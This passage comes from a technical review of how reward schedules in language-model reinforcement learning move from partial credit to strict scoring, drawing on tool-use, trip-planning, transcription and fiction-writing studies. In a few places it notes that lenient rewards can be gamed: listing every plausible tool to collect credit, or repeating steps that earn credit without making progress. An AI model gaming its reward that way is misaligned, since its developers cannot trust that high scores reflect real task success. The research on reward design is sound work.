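When the model was much better at one constraint than the other before training, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When it was about equally good at both before training, both rewards tended to work. Two other small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, behaved the same way on other pairs of constraints. One of OLMo's pairs required at least five pronouns and exactly five more words in each sentence than in the previous one.

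The all-or-nothing reward was unreliable, however. In the Qwen experiments that started with a low rate of full success, the model learned both constraints in roughly half of the runs and neither in the rest. With partial credit, it tended to learn one. Repeating an all-or-nothing run with the same random seed could change the outcome, because small differences in GPU computation affected which responses the model sampled.

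A large gap between the starting rates did not always cause problems either. With partial credit, Qwen learned both constraints in two other pairs that had such a gap. One pair required every standard punctuation mark and at least seven names from a list. The other required an opening verb and a count from 10 to 50 that shows only multiples of 7. The all-or-nothing reward succeeded on one of these pairs and failed on the other. It often failed when the model almost never met both constraints at the start.

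These results support a limited form of the first premise, that small models sometimes settle on the easier of two constraints. They don't show how often this happens, because Shang and colleagues tried several pairs for each model and reported those that behaved in representative ways.

### When one response can meet both requirements

In the theorem, the mediocre and the best response compete, but a single response can meet both an easy constraint, such as starting with a verb, and a hard one, such as having its words in alphabetical order. Suppose a policy meets the easy constraint 60% of the time and the hard one 2% of the time, independently, and that training can adjust the two rates separately. If each constraint is worth 0.5 points, the logit of a constraint with success rate q grows at a rate of 0.5q(1 − q), which is 0.12 for the easy constraint and 0.0098 for the hard one. The policy's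 success rate on the hard constraint rises more slowly but never falls, and the policy eventually learns both.

Under the all-or-nothing reward, success on the hard constraint improves only slightly faster at first, at 0.6q(1 − q), or 0.0118. Success on the easy one improves far more slowly, at 0.0048, because a response that meets the easy constraint gets no reward unless it also meets the hard one.

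Sampling is not a major obstacle at these rates. When 2% of responses satisfy the hard constraint, about 15% of groups of eight contain at least one success, and 86% of groups of 96 do, which is the size Shang and colleagues used for Qwen. For the policy to get stuck, successes must start out much rarer than 2% or become rarer during training.

Conflict between constraints could make a policy less likely to meet the hard one as it learns to meet the easy one. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) measured conflict between pairs of instructions by sampling several responses to each pair. Some instructions were difficult for a model to follow together even though they didn't contradict each other, and such conflicts may partly explain why compliance falls as instructions are added. Suppose a policy initially meets the hard constraint in 2% of responses overall, but in only 0.5% of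 those that meet the easy constraint and 4.25% of the rest. Once the policy meets the easy constraint 95% of the time, its success rate on the hard one has fallen to 0.7%, and only about 5% of groups of eight responses contain one that meets it.

Shared parameters can cause a similar loss when the requirements themselves are compatible. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, studied a small policy that had to choose the right one of two actions in each of two situations. The situations shared one parameter, so learning the right action in one made the right action in the other less likely. If J₁ and J₂ are the two success rates, the second changes at the rate

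2J₂²(1 − J₂)² − J₁(1 − J₁)J₂(1 − J₂).

With success rates of 0.6 and 0.02, this is −0.004, so the weaker skill gets worse while the stronger one improves. The weaker skill recovers only when the stronger one is nearly complete and is improving more slowly. By then the policy rarely takes the right action in situations that need the weaker skill, so it has few successes to learn from.

Schaul and colleagues found that such plateaus were more likely when the starting rates were more unequal. Among runs that started with low performance, 20% went through a period when learning almost stopped. Using a separate network for each situation removed the problem, and so did training on examples the policy had not generated. Their two situations are more like two prompts than two requirements in one prompt, but partial credit, like their objective, is a sum of components. In their example, the plateau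 delays learning, but the policy eventually learns both actions.

Partial credit also fails to distinguish between requirements, a problem that *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) calls reward ambiguity. A response that meets only the hard constraint scores 0.5, the same as one that meets only the easy constraint. When nearly all responses meet the easy one, the group average is also about 0.5, so a response that meets only the hard constraint has almost no advantage. The policy then learns the hard constraint almost entirely from responses that meet both.

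### Losing variety before the hard part is learned

A policy may also stop producing the unusual responses that would include its first successes on a hard constraint. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over possible continuations, and is near zero when one continuation is almost certain. Reinforcing successful responses tends to lower entropy, so the policy samples fewer alternatives and training has fewer to reinforce. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps as it stopped exploring.

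The scoring rule affects this process through the sign of the advantages. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) derives that reinforcing responses that are already likely lowers entropy, while discouraging them tends to raise it. According to *CoRPO* (2025), GRPO can reinforce failed responses when rewards are graded, as with partial credit, which contributes to a premature loss of variety.

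Rare successes have a further disadvantage. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) ranked the correct answers to each problem by their probability before training and found that GRPO usually raised the probability of answers that were already common, but seldom that of the rarest ones. According to *ReCo* (2026), one reason is that common responses are sampled more often and so receive more total reinforcement, which is the effect of π(y) in the rule for logits. If a loss of variety cut the success rate on the hard constraint from 2% to 0.1%, fewer than 1% of groups of eight would contain a success.

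There is some evidence that preserving entropy improves results. In preliminary runs for the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), a stronger entropy bonus prevented entropy collapse more effectively than a weaker one and led to higher test scores. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents, treats falling entropy as a problem only if it persists while the reward has stopped rising. Training then resumes from a checkpoint saved before the collapse, with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. The reasoning is that a policy may appear to have finished learning only because it has become too narrow to find a better strategy.

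Low entropy alone is a poor sign that a policy is stuck, though. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), one training method drove entropy almost to zero early on, yet its models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters solved 61% and 71% of the problems in a mathematics test. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak correlations between measured changes in entropy and those predicted by a standard theory, possibly because the theory assumes a simpler optimizer than the one used. Some reported collapses may be numerical errors, since more precise arithmetic turned a collapse into a rapid rise in entropy in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Most of this work concerns mathematics or agents, so it makes loss of variety a plausible cause of partial solutions in instruction following but doesn't demonstrate it there.

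### What a lenient opening can cost

When a schedule begins with partial credit, all of these effects act on the policy before the strict reward starts. Suppose that in the worked example the mediocre response earns 0.8 until the policy writes it 99% of the time, and −1 from then on. During the lenient stage, the best response's probability falls from 1% to about 0.016%. If the reward had been strict from the beginning, 7.7% of groups of eight would have contained the best response at the start of strict training. After the lenient stage, only 0.13% do, about a sixtieth as many. If the schedule instead switches when the mediocre response reaches 50%, the best response still has a probability of 0.74%.

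*FAPO* describes a related pattern in reasoning tasks, where responses that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning help a model improve early in training, but rewarding them later reinforces unreliable habits. Partial credit can also encourage responses that only imitate progress. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained on scores for intermediate steps often repeat early steps known to earn credit. Its scoring rule for one mathematics problem therefore subtracts 0.3 from responses that keep repeating steps without reaching the right answer. It also gives 0.6 for a known near miss (118 instead of 117) to help models that almost never solve the problem.

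A lenient stage does not cause this damage when partial solutions resemble complete ones. With a similarity of 0.5 in the worked example, the best response becomes more likely from the first step, so the later strict stage has more successes to reinforce. Developers can check whether the lenient stage is helping or hurting by counting complete responses during it. They can't use the average reward for this, because it rises in both cases.

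## Schedules that score the same criteria more strictly

A lenient stage can make complete responses rarer or more common, so we need experiments to find out whether a schedule is worth using. The simplest schedules to study keep the same criteria throughout training and change only how much reward a response gets when it doesn't fully meet them.

To show that such a schedule helps, researchers need to compare it with at least two other training runs of the same length. One keeps the lenient opening reward throughout, and the other uses the strict final reward from the start. Suppose the schedule reaches 60% accuracy and the strict reward reaches 55%. Without the lenient run, researchers can't tell whether tightening the criteria helped, because the lenient reward might also have reached 60%. Similarly, if the schedule beats the lenient reward but there is no strict run, using the strict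 reward from the start might have produced the same gain. A fixed reward of medium strictness is a useful third comparison, since the schedule also passes through intermediate levels of strictness.

Schedules also have more settings to adjust than fixed rewards, such as when scoring gets stricter and how abruptly. If researchers choose these settings using the final test scores, the comparison unfairly favors the schedule.

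### From matching words to matching the whole call

In *Tool Zero*, Zeng, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained language models to use software tools. The model reads a request and a list of tools, then writes a call that names a tool and gives a value for each of its parameters. In one example, the correct call for translating a line of Python into JavaScript has five parts: the name of the code-conversion tool, two parameter names, and two values (the code and "JavaScript").

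The lenient reward counts how many pieces of the right call appear in the response:

r_general = −0.5 + |Y ∩ Y*| / |Y*|,

where Y is the set of pieces in the response and Y* is the set in the right call. A call that is correct except for writing "JS" instead of "JavaScript" has four of the five pieces and earns 0.3. A correct call earns 0.5. The formula ignores the order of the pieces and charges nothing for extra ones, so a response that listed every plausible tool and value could also earn 0.5.

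The strict reward is 1 if the structure and content of the call match the right answer exactly, and 0 otherwise. It adds 0.3 for correctly combining several tools and subtracts 0.3 for each wrong parameter value. A sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, blends the two rewards:

R_tool = σ · r_strict + (1 − σ) · r_general, with σ = 1 / (1 + e^(−κ(t − m))).

Here t is the training step, m = 25 is the step at which both rewards count equally, and κ = 0.1 sets how abruptly the weights change. The strict reward's weight is 8% at step 0, 50% at step 25 and 92% at step 50.

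| Response | Step 0 | Step 25 | Step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct call | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Correct except for one value | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.25 |
| Nothing in common with the right call | −0.46 | −0.25 | −0.04 |

The gap between a correct and a nearly correct call grows from 0.28 to 1.22. In a group that contains only these two kinds of response, the wider gap has no effect, because GRPO divides it by the standard deviation. The wider gap does matter in more varied groups. For example, if a group has one correct call, four nearly correct ones and three with nothing in common with the right answer, a nearly correct call scores 0.23 above the average at step 0 and 0.23 below it at step 50.

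The table also shows that, as a side effect, a nearly correct call earns less than an irrelevant response from about step 35, because only the nearly correct call is penalized for a wrong value. In a group without any correct call, the policy would then learn to prefer irrelevant responses. This does little harm if correct calls are common by then, but it could hold back a weaker model.

To isolate the effect of the switch, Zeng and colleagues compared it with ordinary GRPO on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool use. Ordinary GRPO scored 59.96% and the blended reward scored 62.54%, a gain of 2.6 points. The full method, which also hides tool and parameter names during training so that the model has to rely on their descriptions, scored 65.22%. They describe ordinary GRPO's reward only as a rule-based accuracy reward. It is probably close to the strict endpoint, but without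 the extra bonuses and penalties.

They did not train a model on the lenient reward alone. The nearest evidence is their comparison of schedules with midpoints at steps 0, 25, 50 and 100. Step 25 worked best, and accuracy fell when the lenient stage lasted longer. They suggest that a long lenient stage lets the model exploit the reward or rely on superficial cues, which is plausible for a formula that ignores word order and extra pieces. However, they compared the midpoints on the same benchmark they used for the main results.

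Those headline results make the schedule look more effective than the ablation does. Tool Zero's model scored 65.22%, 6.8 points above ToolACE-8B, but the two models differ in more than the schedule. ToolACE-8B started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and learned by supervised fine-tuning, which means imitating worked examples. Tool Zero's model started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and learned only by reinforcement. Ordinary GRPO accounts for 1.5 of the 6.8 points, the blended reward for 2.6, and the remaining additions for 2.7.

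ToolRL-7B, from a project that also tried abrupt and gradual reward changes, scored 58.38%. It was trained on a subset of two tool-use collections, one of which was also used to train the headline model. Zeng and colleagues group ToolRL-7B with models that had supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The starting model also matters, since the average fell to 63.5% when they applied the full method to the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B.

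The ablation's supervised baseline is also doubtful. Its score of 58.42% is identical to ToolACE-8B's, although the ablation supposedly started from Qwen. Another table in the paper gives a fine-tuned Qwen model only 38.95%. The best evidence for the switch is therefore the comparison with ordinary GRPO, which covers only one of the two endpoints.

### From partial credit to a complete plan

*Planner-R1* provides a more complete comparison. It trained the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen3 to plan multi-day trips using search tools. A plan must satisfy hard constraints that the user states, such as travel dates, and commonsense constraints that the prompt doesn't list, such as journeys not overlapping.

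The reward adds five terms:

r = S(λ₁c + λ₂h + λ₃C + λ₄H + λ₅P).

S is 1 if the plan has the required format and 0 otherwise, so a badly formatted plan earns nothing. The terms c and h are the shares of commonsense and hard constraints that the plan satisfies. C and H are each 1 only if it satisfies every constraint in that category, and P is 1 only if it satisfies all constraints in both. The schedule changes the five weights in two jumps. Suppose a trip has eight commonsense constraints and four hard ones:

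| Stage | Weights λ₁ to λ₅ | Plan that fails one commonsense constraint | Plan that fails one constraint of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 57.5% of full marks | 32.5% |
| 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 33% | 0% |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0% | 0% |

Even in the lenient stage, a plan that corrects its only remaining error gains 42.5% of full marks, because it earns the category term and the final term as well as the share for the constraint itself. Simple partial credit over the same twelve constraints would add only 8%.

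*Planner-R1* compared the schedule with training on each of its three stages alone for all 500 steps. Under the schedule, the 8B model spent 100, 300 and 100 steps in the three stages, and the 32B model spent 50, 350 and 100. The table shows the share of test queries for which the plan met every requirement, averaged over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Reward | 8B model | 32B model |
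|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 throughout | 39.9 ± 4.3 | 42.3 ± 8.0 |
| Stage 2 throughout | 13.3 ± 23.2 | 44.1 ± 9.4 |
| Stage 3 throughout | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 44.3 ± 14.1 |
| Schedule | 27.1 ± 12.6 | 47.0 ± 6.9 |

With the small model, all five runs using the stage 3 reward collapsed, as did three of the five using the stage 2 reward. Before training, this model produced no correctly formatted plans on the test queries. Under the stage 1 reward, its first well-formed plan would score higher than the rest of its group even if it broke several constraints, whereas the stage 3 reward would give that plan nothing.

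The small model avoided this failure under the schedule, but the lenient reward alone did better by 12.8 points on average. The schedule scored 27.1% and the strict final reward alone scored 0%, so comparing only those two would have made the schedule look very successful. Its timing may partly explain why it did worse than the lenient reward. It moved the small model to category-level credit after only 100 steps, and most runs that started with that reward collapsed. A longer lenient stage might have done better.

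For the large model, the schedule had the highest average, 2.7 points above the strict reward and 4.7 above the lenient one, but these differences were not statistically significant. The large model could also learn from the strict reward directly, even though it satisfied all constraints on only 0.6% of test queries before training.

The longest runs used only the lenient reward. The small model peaked at 56.4% over up to 3,000 steps, and the large one at 56.9% over up to 2,000. Partial credit therefore didn't stop either model from improving beyond good but imperfect plans, at least with a reward that rises so much when the last mistake is corrected.

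### Whether the weightings share one optimal policy

*Planner-R1* describes its stages as proper reward shaping and says that all the weightings preserve the same optimal policy. As with the boot descriptions, this holds as long as the policy can write complete responses. The benchmark guarantees that a complete plan exists for every query, but not that the policy can write it.

The claim can fail if the model can't write such plans reliably. Suppose a model has only two strategies. The cautious one always produces a plan that fails one commonsense constraint. The ambitious one produces a complete plan 30% of the time and a badly formatted one otherwise. In stage 1, the cautious strategy earns an average of 57.5% of full marks and the ambitious one 30%. In stage 3, the cautious strategy earns nothing and the ambitious one still earns 30%, so the best available strategy changes from cautious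 to ambitious.

An incomplete plan keeps its partial credit when the episode ends, so the theorem on potential-based shaping, which would rule this out, doesn't apply here. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) identifies a similar problem in rewards that count how many steps of a reference solution a response reaches. Training on them directly can produce policies that do worse on the final outcome. The remedy is to give a response full credit for earlier steps once it reaches a later one that makes them unnecessary. Solutions that take shortcuts then lose no credit, and the partial and final rewards have the same optimal policies. Complete plans in *Planner-R1* also lose no partial credit, since they earn every partial term automatically.

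Even when the optimum is the same, training may not reach it. The small model scored 39.9% under one weighting and 0% under another. Shang and colleagues showed that partial credit can leave a policy satisfying only the easier of two constraints.

### Raising the score to a power

For tasks with a continuous score, a schedule can make the reward stricter by changing the shape of the scoring curve. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *DocPO* when they trained a model to transcribe text, formulas and tables from document images. Their basic score M measures, from 0 to 1, how close a transcription is to the correct one. For tables, M depends on the number of changes needed to turn one table into the other, with structural mistakes counting twice as much as content mistakes.

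The model's reward is M^γ, where the exponent γ rises with the training step s:

γ(s) = 1 + 8(1 − e^(−s/τ)).

The constant τ is about half the total number of steps, so the exponent starts at 1, reaches about 6 halfway through and ends near 8. A controller speeds up the rise when recent rewards vary widely relative to their average. As the exponent rises, imperfect transcriptions earn less, but a perfect one still earns 1 and the ranking of transcriptions stays the same.

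The effect on training depends on what remains after GRPO has standardized the rewards. Suppose a group has three transcriptions that score 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. Their advantages are:

| Score | Exponent 1 | Exponent 4 | Exponent 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.40 | −1.31 | −1.13 |
| 0.8 | +0.54 | +0.20 | −0.18 |
| 0.9 | +0.86 | +1.11 | +1.30 |
| Gap between the best two | 0.32 | 0.91 | 1.48 |

With an exponent of 1, the bad transcription accounts for most of the spread in rewards, and GRPO reinforces the other two almost equally. With an exponent of 4, the two lower rewards are closer together and the best transcription stands out. Above about 5.9, GRPO pushes the policy away from the transcription that scored 0.8.

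This works because the group contains a bad transcription. If the scores are 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, raising the exponent from 1 to 8 only widens the gap between the two highest advantages from 1.22 to 1.27. The curve is nearly straight over such a short range, and dividing by the standard deviation already enlarges the small differences. Wang and colleagues introduced the schedule because good transcriptions receive very similar scores late in training, yet it changes little in groups where every transcription is good. They prove that a higher exponent widens the relative gap between raw rewards, but acknowledge that this does not guarantee a larger gap between advantages.

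For tables, they also compared the schedule with fixed exponents. The test set has 512 tables, and scores are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Exponent | Score |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | 91.70 |
| Fixed at 2 | 92.1 |
| Fixed at 4 | 91.9 |
| Fixed at 8 | 92.3 |
| Rising, without the controller | 92.73 |
| Rising, with the controller | 93.01 |

The comparison includes fixed exponents of 1, 2, 4 and 8, where 1 is the lenient endpoint and 8 is very close to where the schedule ends. The schedule beats the best fixed exponent by 0.7 points, or 0.4 without the controller. These margins are small, and the results for fixed exponents of 2, 4 and 8 differ by up to 0.4 points in no clear order, which suggests that chance could account for much of the schedule's lead. Wang and colleagues report one score per setting and no spread across repeated runs.

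The schedule also gave better results than the unbent score on other material. The result rose from 87.21 to 90.60 on a harder set of tables and from 87.69 to 92.88 on hard formulas. The error rate for ordinary text fell from 0.0238 to 0.0125. For text and formulas, Wang and colleagues did not test a fixed high exponent, which might have produced the same gains.

They also tried other fixed ways to bend the curve in a smaller experiment with 80,000 samples. A reward that is zero for scores below 0.8 and rises linearly above that reached 90.53 overall, an S-shaped curve reached 91.05, and the schedule reached 92.18. During training, response diversity and policy entropy stayed close to those of a run with the unbent score, so there was no sign that the sharper reward narrowed the policy.

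### Sharper scores for numerical estimates

Jiao, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Operator*, applied a similar idea to questions about distances and sizes in images and videos. Their reward for an estimate is

r = 2 / (1 + e^(ke)),

where e is the squared error and k is the sharpness. An exact answer always earns 1. As k grows, the reward for any other answer falls towards 0, so the rule approaches one that accepts only exact answers. The sharpness follows an S-shaped schedule between 1 and 100 and changes fastest in the middle of training. If the answers are in metres, the rewards are:

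| Error | Start (k ≈ 1.7) | Middle (k ≈ 50) | End (k ≈ 99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 20 cm | 0.97 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| 50 cm | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Jiao and colleagues justify the schedule by the slope of this curve. With a high k, the reward is almost flat for large errors, and with a low k it is almost flat near the right answer. But GRPO never uses the slope. It compares the rewards of sampled answers, and dividing by the standard deviation can magnify even tiny differences. The slope therefore justifies the schedule only if small differences in reward are a problem for some other reason, such as rounding errors or competition from the part of the reward that checks the format.

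The method also changes GRPO by multiplying each response's advantage by its reward r, so the schedule affects both which answers training favors and how strongly the policy learns from them. For example, an answer that is 20 cm off but still the best in its group keeps 97% of its advantage at the start of training and only 4% at the end.

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO, reward of 0 or 1 | 54.4% |
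| Ordinary GRPO, smooth reward, fixed k | 53.8% |
| Changed GRPO, smooth reward, fixed k | 55.4% |
| Changed GRPO, k rising in a straight line | 58.9% |
| Changed GRPO, k rising along an S-shaped curve | 60.0% |

The fair comparison is among the last three rows, where the schedule adds 3.5 to 4.6 points. But Jiao and colleagues don't state the fixed value of k, so we can't tell whether they compared the schedule with its lenient endpoint (k = 1), its strict endpoint (k = 100), or some other value. The reward of 0 or 1 is even stricter than the end of the schedule, but they paired it with ordinary GRPO. They also report no run that clearly combines the schedule with ordinary GRPO, so the results don't show whether the schedule would help without the other change.

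Starting the schedule at 0.1, 0.5 or 1 made almost no difference to accuracy, but starting at 5 reduced it to 54.5%. The standard schedule passes 5 less than a fifth of the way through training, so the entire drop in accuracy would have to come from that short early period. Ending the schedule at 25 gave 54.8% and ending at 400 gave 57.9%, both worse than ending at 100.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the reported speed of learning. The slowest method in the table needed 390 steps to reach 95% of its best accuracy, so the runs must have lasted at least that long. The standard S-shaped schedule reached 95% of its own best, an accuracy of 57.0%, after only 130 steps. If all runs had the same length, k was at most about 17 at that point, so it is odd that a schedule ending at k = 25 finished at only 54.8%. Accuracy may vary by several points between runs, in which case the gain from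 the schedule is uncertain too.

### Shrinking tolerances

Other schedules reduce how large an error a response can contain and still earn reward. *One RL to See Them All* (2025) trains models that draw boxes around objects in images. A box's score is the area it shares with the correct box, divided by the total area the two cover, and the model receives this score as reward only if it exceeds a threshold. The threshold rises in three stages. If the thresholds were 0.5, 0.75 and 0.95, a box of the right size shifted sideways by a quarter of its width would score 0.6 and earn reward only in the first stage. A box shifted by a tenth would score 0.82 and earn reward in the first two. The paper's stated reason for the schedule is that a loose threshold barely distinguishes between rough boxes, while a very strict one gives an untrained model almost no reward.

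In *Train Long, Think Short* (2025), the shrinking quantity is the length of a model's reasoning. The allowed number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, is

B(t) = max(1, B₀ · γ^⌊t/T⌋).

B₀ is the initial budget, γ is a factor between 0 and 1, and T is the number of steps between reductions. For example, a budget of 256 tokens that halves every 100 steps falls to 128 after 100 steps and 64 after 200. The main comparison is with a budget fixed at the final value throughout training. This can show whether a larger budget early in training improves the final short answers, but not whether keeping a generous budget throughout would have any drawback other than longer answers.

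Safe reinforcement learning provides an example outside language models, where the strict requirement may be easier to meet than the task. In *Safety Modulation*, Zhang and Guo (2025) trained simulated robots to reach goals, press buttons and push objects while avoiding hazards, with a limit of 25 safety violations per episode on average. A robot can stay within this limit by remaining in a safe area and achieving little. Zhang and Guo worried that a strict limit from the start would push robots into this partial solution before they had explored enough. The network that predicts future violations is also unreliable early in training, so robots may be penalized for harmless actions.

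They therefore start with a limit of 50 and lower it steadily to 25 over the first 50 epochs:

d′ = (2 − min(50, n)/50) · 25,

where n is the number of the epoch. With 30,000 steps per epoch and 10 million steps in total, the limit reaches its final value after 15% of training. At each step, they multiply the robot's ordinary reward by a weight that depends on C, the violations so far plus those predicted for the rest of the episode. The weight is almost exactly

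1 − 3^(C − d′).

Although the limit falls gradually, the reward for a given level of risk drops very suddenly when the limit passes that level. Suppose C is 30. At the start, the weight is almost 1 and the robot keeps its full reward. At epoch 40, the limit has fallen to 30 and the weight is 0. By epoch 50, the weight is −242, so an action that would have earned 1 point at the start now earns −242.

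Zhang and Guo compared the schedule with a fixed limit of 25 on two tasks, with three runs each. On the easier task, the fixed limit led to much lower rewards early in training. On the harder task, with more hazards and obstacles, it led to significantly lower rewards that varied more between runs. The choice affected the robots' task performance more than their safety. This supports the idea that early leniency can prevent a policy from settling on behavior that is safe but unhelpful.

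Zhang and Guo trained robots with a fixed limit only at the strict endpoint, not at 50. The missing run matters less here than it does for the language models, because a robot that used all 50 allowed violations would break the rule it is supposed to learn. The run would still show how much performance the robots lose when the limit tightens.

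## Schedules that add or replace criteria

Scoring the same criteria more strictly does little once every sampled response fully meets them. If all eight boot descriptions are short, begin with "Built" and sound warm, some may still be much better written than others, but the policy can learn from the difference only if the reward measures something new.

Often only some of the criteria saturate, meaning that every sampled response meets them. If all eight descriptions are short and begin with "Built" but only three are warm, only tone still affects the policy. Deleting the other two criteria wouldn't change GRPO's standardized advantages for this group. It would help somewhat in variants that don't divide by the standard deviation, because the two saturated criteria shrink every advantage there to a third. The benefit of changing a rubric must therefore come mainly from the criteria that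 a developer adds.

Deleting saturated criteria also risks bringing back the behavior they penalized. Even if 99% of the policy's descriptions are short, the length criterion still penalizes the occasional long one. Without it, descriptions could gradually grow longer again.

### Replacing criteria that every response meets

Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested replacement criteria in *RARE*. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to write video scripts, and gave each request its own rubric of three to eight criteria. Whenever all eight sampled scripts earned full marks on a criterion, a stronger model compared the scripts and wrote a replacement based on a difference in quality that the rest of the rubric missed. A judge scored the same eight scripts on the replacement before the policy learned from them. Criteria that every script failed stayed in the rubric, because the policy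 could still learn to meet them.

In one example, all eight scripts contained everything requested, including a ghost. The new criterion was whether the story explained its supernatural events. A script whose ending accounted for the earlier clues kept full marks. Another, which revealed the ghost to be a fear of failure but left the events unexplained, scored zero.

Across 3,336 such replacements, 78% gave the eight scripts different scores again. Of 846 new criteria that had lowered scores in the first pass through the data and were still in use when the same requests came up later, 24.5% now gave all eight scripts full marks.

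Whether the new criteria described strengths or flaws also mattered. One version of the method used criteria that described a desirable quality, another used criteria that described a flaw in at least one script, and a third mixed the two. Tian and colleagues tested the resulting models on 596 new requests, using twelve fixed measures of quality. The scores below range from 0 to 100, and each trained model's score is the average of four runs.

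| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 63.7 |
| Fixed rubric for each request | 72.0 |
| Replacements that describe qualities | 74.0 |
| Replacements of both kinds | 74.6 |
| Replacements that describe flaws | 75.8 |

Criteria about flaws restored differences in score more often than criteria about qualities (78% against 68% of the time) and were slower to saturate.

Tian and colleagues also ran a more controlled test, on a version of the method that periodically revises one rubric shared by all requests for a type of video. At the first revision, they made two copies of the partly trained model and trained one with the old rubric and the other with the revised one, using the same data in the same order. Averaged over three types of video, the copy with the revised rubric led by 0.12 points after 5 steps and 0.79 points after 20. The revised rubric is the likely cause of the lead, since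 the two copies had the same history and data. But the test covers only one revision per type of video, and it doesn't isolate strictness, because the model that revises the rubrics makes easy criteria more demanding but also breaks criteria that are too hard into simpler ones.

The feared backsliding on replaced criteria was limited. At the end of training, 90% of newly sampled scripts still earned full marks on those criteria, up from 87% halfway through.

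A small group of responses can appear saturated when a larger group would not. Tian and colleagues took random sets of four scripts from each group of eight, and 13% of the sets appeared saturated although the full group was not. A schedule that samples only four responses would therefore discard some criteria that still distinguish between responses.

### One new criterion every 100 steps

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) adds a new criterion at fixed intervals, rather than when an existing one saturates, and keeps all the old ones. The main experiments train Qwen3-4B to write short fiction. The judge is a frozen copy of the model from before training, because a model can often recognize a better story than it usually writes.

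The judge compares the eight stories for a prompt two at a time and picks a winner on each criterion. A story's score on a criterion is the share of the other seven stories that it beats. The total reward is a weighted sum of these scores, with half the weight on the newest criterion and the other half split equally among all earlier criteria.

Training starts with one criterion, which is whether the story does what the prompt requires. It then adds a criterion every 100 steps, starting with plot at step 100 and character at step 200, and ending with originality, the thirteenth, at step 1,200.

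| From step | Criteria in use | Weight of the newest | Weight of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 3 | 50% | 25% |
| 600 | 7 | 50% | 8.3% |
| 1,200 | 13 | 50% | 4.2% |

Suppose a story beats all seven others at following the prompt, five on plot, and one on character. It earns 0.86 at step 100, far above average, but 0.50 at step 200, once character counts. Because 0.50 is exactly average, the policy no longer learns to write more stories like it.

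The average reward is always 0.50, because every comparison has one winner and one loser. As with the rats' percentile schedule, it therefore can't be used to measure progress. No criterion can saturate in the usual sense, since the judge still has to pick winners when all the stories are good. But the judge must also choose between two equally good stories, and that choice is noise. The method also requires many comparisons. Eight stories form 28 pairs, so thirteen criteria require 364 for each prompt.

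Motwani and colleagues chose the interval of 100 steps by training models on one criterion each for 200 steps. Each model's stories kept improving on its criterion, but their overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined. These runs are also a short test of the lenient endpoint, where only one criterion counts, and they suggest that a policy does overdo a single requirement under those conditions.

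The schedule also preserved variety. The policy kept 93% of its initial entropy when trained with the schedule, compared with 73% when trained with a fixed rubric. The schedule made the stories less repetitive than the untrained model's, while a fixed rubric made them more repetitive. Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the untrained model's 70.5% of the time, but they did not compare the schedule with a fixed rubric.

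### How much the curriculum contributes

Unlike ordinary rubric training, the full method adds criteria gradually and compares stories in pairs. Motwani and colleagues removed each of these features in turn. They also tried a fixed rubric with randomly dropped criteria, a schedule that gives the newest criterion no extra weight, and three schedules with the criteria in random order.

The table gives results on three writing benchmarks, with win rates measured against the untrained model. Creative Writing v3 also has a chess-style Elo rating, on which the untrained model has 1,000 points. In LechMazur, every story has ten required elements.

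| Training | FictionBench wins | Creative Writing wins | Creative Writing Elo | LechMazur score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, separate scores | 57.5% | 61.1% | 1210 | 80.3 |
| Fixed rubric, separate scores, random dropping | 65.7% | 55.4% | 1166 | 80.9 |
| Fixed rubric, pairs | 69.6% | 68.2% | 1195 | 82.0 |
| Schedule, separate scores | 55.7% | 61.4% | 1357 | 79.6 |
| Schedule, pairs (full method) | 73.9% | 69.3% | 1577 | 80.9 |
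| Schedule, pairs, no extra weight | 72.1% | 66.1% | 1445 | 81.4 |
| Random order 1 | 73.9% | 51.4% | 1638 | 80.9 |
| Random order 2 | 79.6% | 62.1% | 1548 | 80.2 |
| Random order 3 | 81.0% | 72.1% | 1421 | 80.2 |

On FictionBench, most of the improvement comes from having the judge compare stories in pairs. The schedule adds another 4.3 percentage points to that, but it does slightly worse than the fixed rubric when the judge scores each story separately. An evaluation on this benchmark uses only 40 pairs of stories, so the sampling error could be as large as 7 points, even though the judge compares each pair seven times.

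On the other benchmarks, the schedule's effect depends on the measure. On Creative Writing, adding the schedule to pairwise training raises the Elo score by 382 points but the win rate by only 1.1 points. On LechMazur, it lowers the score from 82.0 to 80.9. LechMazur is the closest of the three benchmarks to instruction following, because it checks whether a story includes what the prompt requires.

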